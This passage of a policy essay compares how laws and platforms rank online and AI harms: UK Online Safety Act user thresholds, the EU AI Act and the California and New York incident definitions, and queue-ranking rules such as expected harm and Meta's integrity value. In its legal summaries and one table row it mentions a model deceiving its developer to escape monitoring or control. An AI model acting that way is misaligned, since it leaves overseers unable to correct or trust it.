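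In August 2025 Johnson dismissed the challenge but warned that his decision was not "a green light" to seriously impede Wikipedia's operations. The foundation did not appeal. It wrote in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, that the ruling gave Ofcom a chance to "creatively interpret" the rules. On 10 July 2026 Ofcom told the foundation that Wikipedia was not currently in Category 1.

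Wikipedia is instead on a list of "emerging" services, which have no extra duties. Services need at least 25.5 million UK users to qualify for the list, and the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that Wikipedia has only about half a million more than that. MLex's *Wikipedia renews calls for UK online safety rethink despite categorization reprieve* (2026) reported that the foundation says a future Category 1 designation "remains an existential threat".

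Because the rule relied on user numbers, it left out the forum, a small service linked to many deaths, and came close to including Wikipedia, a large one with little evidence of harm. Raising the threshold would protect Wikipedia but leave out more small, dangerous services. Lowering it enough to include the forum would add thousands of harmless ones. The government could exempt low-risk services and write a separate rule for small dangerous ones, but both would require a judgment about risk that can't be made from user numbers.

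### Why legislators still count users

A size threshold tells a company in advance whether a law applies to it. It also limits the regulator's power over speech, since an official can't impose extra duties on a website merely because she dislikes what people write there. Johnson accepted that a broad rule can be lawful even if it covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, and noted that nobody had proposed a fully worked-out alternative.

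This defence is strongest when officials have thousands of decisions to make, as with welfare benefits. Johnson agreed that Category 1 was different, because fewer than 20 services were likely to qualify. Ofcom could probably have assessed each individually, but Parliament had chosen general thresholds.

Audience size can also be hard to check. Ofcom had to consider whether Wikipedia's visitors were people or bots, whether they were in the UK and whether volunteer moderators counted as users. It published the register more than 16 months after the regulations took effect, partly because of the Wikimedia case. But deciding how dangerous each service is would probably take even longer and lead to more lawsuits.

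Proportionality is another good reason for a threshold. Someone who runs a small hobby forum can't produce the reports that Meta can. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) notes that critics already complain that the Act discourages small, low-risk forums. But audience size is a poor measure of an organization's means. Wikipedia, for example, has a huge audience and little money to spare. The revenue threshold in California and New York is a more direct measure.

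Ofcom has also sought a more useful count than total users, asking Meta, TikTok and X how many users had been exposed to harmful content. The companies lost a High Court challenge to its demands in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). Ofcom would learn much more about X from the number of users exposed than from the size of X's total audience.

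### Laws that wait for serious harm

Severity triggers avoid the problem of audience size by starting from what happened. The EU's AI Act calls an event a serious incident if an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
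- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough, and the number of people who saw the output is irrelevant.

California's SB 53 defines its term, "critical safety incident", much more narrowly. One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

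Three other kinds of incident do not require 50 victims. Two involve death or bodily injury, one after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the other after the developer loses control of the model. The third requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's definitions closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

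| Law | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | "without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |

New York has the strictest general deadline, but a short deadline helps little when an event falls outside the definition. The next table applies the definitions to harms like those in earlier sections, assuming each happened where the law applies. The EU answers also assume that the system or model is one whose provider has reporting duties.

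| Event | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | yes, if it contributed to the death | no |
| A pupil sends classmates an AI-made nude of a girl | possibly, through her rights or her health | no |
| A criminal uses an AI agent to extort 17 organisations | possibly, depending on the damage | no, if a person directed the agent and losses stayed below $1 billion |
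| A user plans a shooting with a chatbot's help | yes, if the help contributed to a death or serious injury | no |
| Police find an AI-assisted biological weapon before anyone uses it | probably not | probably not |
| The same weapon kills 60 people | yes | yes |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring | not without one of the listed results | yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

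The EU definition includes far more low-reach harm, but companies will often dispute whether a chatbot contributed to a death. The state definitions exclude most of these harms because of both the number of people affected and how the harm came about. The 35 people killed or injured in Tumbler Ridge are fewer than California's minimum of 51. But even a shooting with 100 victims would not count if a person planned and carried it out with ordinary advice from a chatbot.

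California's 24-hour rule would not fill this gap. It applies only to critical safety incidents, so a company that reads a credible plan for a school shooting has no duty under SB 53 to call the police, though it may have duties under other laws.

The EU and state definitions would do little to help a reviewer who finds early signs of a biological plot. However, both states require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks before anything goes wrong. Because these duties depend on capability rather than the number of deaths, they are more useful than incident reports for preventing an attack.

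The state laws also count harm within a "single incident", so small cases don't add up. If the same chatbot fault contributed to 60 suicides in 60 towns, each death would be a separate incident with one victim. Neither state would require a report under these laws, although more people would have died than in many of the disasters the laws were written for.

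## Ranking rules that combine severity, likelihood and reach

A law can use a single trigger because it only has to define which companies or events it covers, but a reviewer has to rank a threat, a scam and a viral video against one another. Four kinds of rule are meant to do this.

| Rule | How it ranks cases | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | probability × people harmed × severity for each | an estimate of all three for every case | the estimates may be little better than guesses |
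| Severity tiers | by tier, then by reach within each tier | a tier and a view count for every case | a far-fetched threat outranks a near-certain lesser harm |
| Integrity value | (predicted future views + constant) × severity | a forecast of views and a number for each type of violation | it counts viewers, who may not be the victims |
| Structured expert judgement | trained people answer set questions, then decide | time and the full context | it is slow, and experts may disagree |

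### Six cases in two orders

The next table scores six invented cases by expected harm, on a scale where a death or grave injury counts as 10,000.

| Case | People exposed | Probability of harm | People harmed | Severity for each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral misleading video | 2,000,000 | 0.9 | 2,000,000 | 0.0005 | 900 |
| Spam | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 | 0.0001 | 50 |
| Influence posts that readers ignore | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.0005 | 1.5 |
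| Fraud scripts | 400 | 0.8 | 400 | 5 | 1,600 |
| Intimate image | 30 | 0.9 | 1 | 300 | 270 |
| Threat to a school | 1 | 0.02 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The rows are in order of exposure. Ranked by expected harm, the threat moves from last place to first, followed by the fraud scripts, the video, the image, the spam and the influence posts. The video drops only two places, so a very large audience still has a large effect on rank. The influence posts fall from third to last.

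The threat's rank depends heavily on its probability. At 0.2% instead of 2%, it scores 200 and falls below the image. But a reviewer doesn't need an exact figure, because the threat ranks first at any probability above 1.6% (about 1 in 60), ahead of the video above 0.9%, and ahead of the image above 0.27%. Judging whether a threat is more or less likely than 1 in 60 is much easier than choosing between 2% and 3%.

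The formula also counts all the harm in a case, but reviewers can prevent only the harm that hasn't happened yet. If nine-tenths of the video's viewers have already watched it, removing it now prevents at most 90 points of harm, so it ranks below the image. Nobody has attacked the school yet, so reviewers could still prevent all 2,000 points of harm from the threat.

### Tiers and a minimum likelihood

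Emergency services already sort cases by severity. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes how American police dispatchers give each call a priority code. Shootings and violent felonies in progress get the most urgent code, while most calls usually get a lower one.

A company could sort cases into three tiers: danger to life, serious harm to identifiable people, and everything else. If it ranked cases within each tier by the number of people exposed, the order would be the threat, the fraud scripts, the image, the video, the spam and the influence posts. This is close to the order by expected harm, but doesn't require deciding how many annoyed viewers are as bad as one death. The tiers also fit the philosophical view that no number of trivial harms should outweigh a grave one.

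However, the threat would stay in first place even if its probability were one in a million. A company can set a minimum likelihood for the top tier, but then small differences between estimates near the minimum matter too much. With a minimum of 1%, a threat that a reviewer puts at 1.1% goes to the front, while one at 0.9% may wait behind every scam in the queue. A company could reduce this problem by sending cases just below the minimum for a quick second review.

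### What the constant does

In 2018 Facebook's head of analytics thought the company couldn't compare the impact of different violations numerically. By 2021 Meta was doing so. Avadhanula and colleagues define the integrity value of removing a post as

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Severity is a number that Meta assigns to each type of violation, with zero for a post that breaks no rule. A statistical model fitted to the history of similar posts by similar users forecasts views, assuming that each view makes further views more likely.

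Without the constant, a credible threat in a private chat would score zero, the same as a harmless joke that nobody will read again. A constant of 1,000 scores the threat as though another 1,000 people would see it. Meta tunes the constant to give enough priority to severe posts that aren't going viral.

A post with no future views outranks one with V future views if it is more than 1 + V/constant times as severe. If V is two million, it must be more than 2,001 times as severe when the constant is 1,000, but only more than 21 times as severe when the constant is 100,000. A larger constant therefore gives severity more weight, and a very large one makes the ranking depend almost entirely on severity.

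This example applies the rule to the six cases, using the number of people exposed as the forecast, assuming the threat gets no future views, and multiplying each severity by its probability. Without a constant, the threat scores zero and ranks last, but with a constant of 100 it scores 20,000 and ranks second to the intimate image, which scores 35,100. The image ranks first because the formula applies the full severity of 300 to every view, treating 30 viewers as 30 victims. A severity of 10 per view would lower its score to 1,170, below the fraud scripts. The formula also has no term for the ten people at the school, so a company would have to include them in the severity or leave them out.

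Meta may not get the full benefit of the constant. Avadhanula and colleagues judge their system by the total integrity value of the posts it sends to reviewers. But the queue ranks posts by how fast their estimated integrity value is changing, and Lykouris and Weng describe it the same way. Adding a constant to predicted views doesn't affect how fast they change. If Meta applies the rule literally, a severe post with no new views would add to the total once reviewed but would never reach the front of the queue. Neither paper explains how Meta handles this.

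### Where the severity numbers come from

Three of the four rules need someone to judge how severe each harm is, and the fourth leaves that to the experts. To study how people make this judgement, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 52 people, 40 of them experts in fields such as content policy, law and mental health, and asked them to sort 20 kinds of harmful content by severity. Participants described physical, emotional, relational and financial harm. Eight considerations changed how severe a harm seemed, including how vulnerable the victim was, how urgent the danger was and how many people it affected.

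Scale was only one of eight considerations. Participants also distinguished the target of an attack from people who merely see it, and mostly thought the target suffered more. On that view, a count of viewers measures the group that suffers less.

Participants mostly agreed on how each consideration affected severity, but not on whether harm is worse in public or in private. Some would give more weight to an insult in front of a thousand strangers, and others to one in a private message. They also disagreed about how much victims' own choices matter. One participant ranked sharing intimate images without consent as less important because he would blame himself for having sent the picture. A company that averaged these answers would give less weight to the woman in the invented case because some people blame victims.

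Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues tried to measure severity numerically in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries, asking each about 33 of 66 kinds of harmful content. For each kind, respondents said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They could enter any amount, so they could rate one harm as a thousand times worse than another.

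In every country, average severity rose roughly exponentially from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The fitted curve is

severity = A × e^(k × rank)

where the least severe item has rank 1 and the most severe has rank 66. In the United States k was 0.029, so severity doubled about every 24 places. Americans rated images of child exploitation almost 15 times as severe as engagement abuse, such as clickbait. When the same people used a five-point scale of how upsetting the content was, the ratio was only about 1.9.

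Any company that multiplies views by a severity score from 1 to 5 has a serious problem. The worst possible case gets only five times the weight of the mildest, so a mild post with six times the audience always ranks higher. Such scores are fine for sorting cases into tiers, but they shouldn't be multiplied.

Even a ratio of 15 is far too small to use this way, because it would rank a clickbait post above an image of child abuse if the post had 16 times as many views. Presumably few of the respondents would accept that. The method probably compressed the differences, because the researchers capped the highest 5% of answers, rescaled each person's answers to run from zero to the same maximum, and averaged the answers of people who disagreed. The survey is therefore better evidence that severity rises steeply than it is of the size of the increase.

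The eight countries agreed most about the most and least severe content and disagreed most about the content in between. For 18 of the 66 kinds of content, the highest and lowest national rankings were at least 33 places apart. Intimate images shared without consent ranked relatively high in Egypt and relatively low in Brazil and the United States. A platform could use different weights in each country, but a woman in Brazil may suffer as much as one in Egypt even if people in her country rank the harm lower. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating ordinary users' opinions as the standard for policy, partly because people who have never experienced a harm may not understand it.

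Scales designed for AI incidents mostly grade events after they happen. The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, includes severity among its 29 criteria. It distinguishes a hazard, which could have caused harm, from an incident, a serious incident and a disaster. A single death is enough for a serious incident, while a disaster has to disrupt a whole community or society. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to score the harm in cases from the AI Incident Database. These scores can help researchers judge an incident by more than the number of news stories about it. But the model has to rely on what journalists reported, and a reviewer who hasn't yet opened a conversation has even less information.

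### Asking set questions

If the numbers are this uncertain, a company may prefer to have trained people answer the same questions about each case. Sehat, Li and colleagues built a framework of such questions for fact-checkers, who face far more false claims than they have time to check. *Misinformation as a Harm* (2024) reports interviews with 23 professionals around the world, who cared a great deal about harm but usually set priorities ad hoc.

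Their framework, FABLE, has five headings: fragmentation (whether the message divides people), actionability (whether it could lead someone to act), believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness (whether it takes advantage of people's weaknesses). Only likelihood of spread is directly about reach. The message urging 200 neighbours to go to a falsely accused man's home could score zero on EU DisinfoLab's index, but a fact-checker using FABLE would notice that it could easily lead someone to act.

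FABLE doesn't cover everything an AI company has to review, because believability matters for a rumour but not for a working piece of malware. Anthropic's *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms* (2025) is broader, covering physical, psychological, economic and societal impacts as well as impacts on people's autonomy. For each, the company considers factors such as likelihood, scale, duration and how much the technology contributed. It doesn't publish weights or a formula for combining these factors, so two careful people could assess every factor the same way and still rank two cases differently.

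OpenAI uses structured criteria too, but only to investigate the few cases that reviewers have already escalated. Slow, careful judgement makes sense at that stage, but it can't help cases that reviewers don't escalate, so the company also needs a quicker rule for the first reading.

Without shared questions for ranking reports, the order can depend on who is working that day. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators. Some worked through their queue in order, some looked for urgent or severe reports, and some began with reports from people rather than software. Most regularly left the queue to check the surrounding conversation or the user's history. Some of this variety is deliberate, because Reddit's communities set their own rules, but a company handling threats to life has less reason to accept it.

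### Ranking by what AI added

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. An AI company may care more about the uplift from its model than about how bad a case is overall.

Its September 2026 report gives examples from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. In one break-in, they went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they used one software provider to reach the data of roughly 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. One member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

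These figures show what the criminals did with AI, but uplift also depends on what they would have done without it, which nobody observed. Without AI, skilled hackers might have taken control of the cloud systems in four hours or in four weeks. Investigators can compare these attacks with similar ones from before AI, though the attackers and their targets will differ.

Whether uplift is the right basis for ranking depends on what the company can do about a case. Suppose a man planning an attack has a 2% chance of carrying it out with a chatbot's help and a 1.8% chance without it. Banning him removes at most a tenth of the expected harm, while a timely call to the police might prevent all of it. If scammers need the chatbot to translate every message, a ban could prevent most of the harm. The company can rank possible bans by uplift, but it should rank possible warnings by total expected harm,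 because a dangerous person may need little help from the chatbot.

### Weights, guesses and crowded top tiers

Ranking incidents by views implicitly weights them, because it treats every view as equally harmful. Few people would defend that assumption if they saw it written down. Severity weights can fairly be called subjective too, but publishing them lets people challenge specific values.

A company can also test how much the weights matter by supposing that any one of the six expected-harm scores is ten times too high or too low. The threat, fraud scripts, video and image could change places with one another, and the spam could overtake the image. But the spam couldn't pass the other three, and the influence posts would stay last. If reviewers have time for four cases, the only doubtful choice is between the image and the spam. People also agree most about which harms are most and least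 severe, so disputed weights are likely to affect the middle of the queue more than its ends.

Guessed probabilities are harder to defend. A student's question about a virus might have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a million deaths. On the scale above, it would score 10,000, five times as much as the threat to the school. But a reviewer can't tell from the question whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion, and at one in a billion the score would be 10. If the rule accepts any number a reviewer can imagine, the largest hypothetical disasters will fill the queue.

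Reviewers would do better to start from how often similar cases have proved real, and to raise the probability only for specific evidence, such as a named target or an attempt to buy materials. The most extreme subjects have too few past cases for this to work well, so they need their own specialists. Reviewers can also estimate in broad bands, such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, which is as precise as most of these judgements can be.

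Reading a case can also improve the estimate. Lykouris and Weng point out that reviewers' time is often best spent on posts whose harm varies a lot from one to the next, even if the average post of that kind is clearly harmless. Messages that mention a school shooting are a good example, because ten minutes of reading the context may move a 2% chance to almost zero or to 50%. A reviewer would learn very little from another copy of a known spam message.

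People also tend to use top-severity labels more once they learn that these get a quick response. ADL's *Hate Severity Report Option*, a guide to reporting tools from an American anti-hate organisation, warns that hateful groups could flood the high-priority queue with harmless content. Suppose a team can read 1,000 cases a day. If 200 have the top label, it can read all of them and 800 others. If 1,500 have it, the team leaves 500 of them unread and reads no others.

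ADL suggests wording and ordering the options so that abusers can't tell which has the highest priority. This might deter some of them, but a frightened person needs to know which option will get help. A company could instead track how often each source's urgent labels turn out to be justified and give less weight to sources that are usually wrong. It should never reduce that weight to zero, because someone whose first nine urgent reports were false alarms may be right the tenth time.

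### Keeping time for cases with few viewers

A company could reserve part of its reviewers' time for cases with a small audience. If a team reads 1,000 cases a day and keeps 100 places for private conversations, it skips the cases ranked 901st to 1,000th on its main list. It valued those cases least, so it loses much less than a tenth of the benefit.

Meta once gave each type of violation a fixed quota of reviewers' time, but Avadhanula and colleagues say this couldn't keep up with rapid changes in what people posted. Meta moved to a single ranking for all types, then to a system that continually adjusts how much weight it gives each of its risk models. In an August 2021 test covering more than two million reviews, the newer system raised total integrity value by 13% over the single ranking, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%. To match that gain with the single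 ranking, Meta would have needed about 780,000 more hours of reviewers' time a year.

This is good evidence that a flexible system can beat a rigid one, but weaker evidence against a reserve for private cases. Integrity value depends largely on predicted views, so time spent on a case with no audience may look wasted by that measure even if it saves a life. A company can also make the reserve flexible by letting reviewers return to the main list when there are too few credible private cases to fill it. Makhijani and colleagues likewise found that splitting reviewers' time could beat a strict order once there were enough reviewers.

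### Reopening dismissed flags

Any ranking rule can be wrong about a whole class of cases without anyone noticing, because people read only what the rule sends them. Meta's system partly guards against this by adding a margin to a risk model's predicted severity when reviewers have checked few of the posts that model flagged. The margin shrinks as more results come in. This helped when people began using certain emojis to abuse black footballers after the 2021 European Championship final. Meta quickly added a model for those emojis in posts about football, and the system could use reviewers' decisions to estimate how reliable the new model was.

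Lykouris and Weng show that optimistic estimates alone may not be enough for software to learn which posts to remove. They simulated two kinds of post over 100,000 rounds, one harmful half the time and the other 95% of the time. When the learning rule relied only on optimistic estimates, reviewers never saw a post of the more harmful kind, because the queue for the other kind was always longer, so the software never learned to remove them. When they gave priority to posts the software could learn from, with no more than one such post waiting at a time, it soon learned the difference. Their model is simple and assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, but the same failure could easily happen in a real queue.

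Random audits are a simple way to look for such failures. Suppose a company dismisses 100,000 flags a week and asks experienced staff to reread a random 1,000 of them. If they find three that someone should have escalated, the best estimate is about 300 missed cases a week, though the true number could plausibly be from 60 to 880. Even the lower figure would justify changing the rule. The staff shouldn't know the original decision, or they may be inclined to agree with it.

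Lykouris and Weng object that setting aside a fixed share of reviewers to label posts can waste their time when the queue is long. This is a reasonable concern for a small team, since auditing 1,000 flags at fifteen minutes each takes 250 hours. But a company that never reopens dismissed cases has no good way to find out what it is missing. Companies can make the audit more efficient by sampling threats and other severe subjects more heavily and reweighting the results, as Pinterest does, though they will still miss most of the rarest cases.

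Publishing outcomes would also let outsiders check the rule. For each tier, a company could report how many cases it opened, how long they had waited, how many proved serious and what an audit of the dismissed cases found. It could report private and public cases separately, giving ranges where exact numbers might identify someone. If the share of urgent cases that prove serious falls from 40% to 8%, the company is probably labeling too many cases urgent.

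Reviewers can also use outcomes to correct the guesses in the formula. If threats like the one in the example have a 2% chance of leading to an attack, about 20 of every 1,000 should prove serious. If a thorough follow-up found independent evidence of a plan in only two of the 1,000, the probability should be nearer 0.2%, and reviewers should open the intimate image first.
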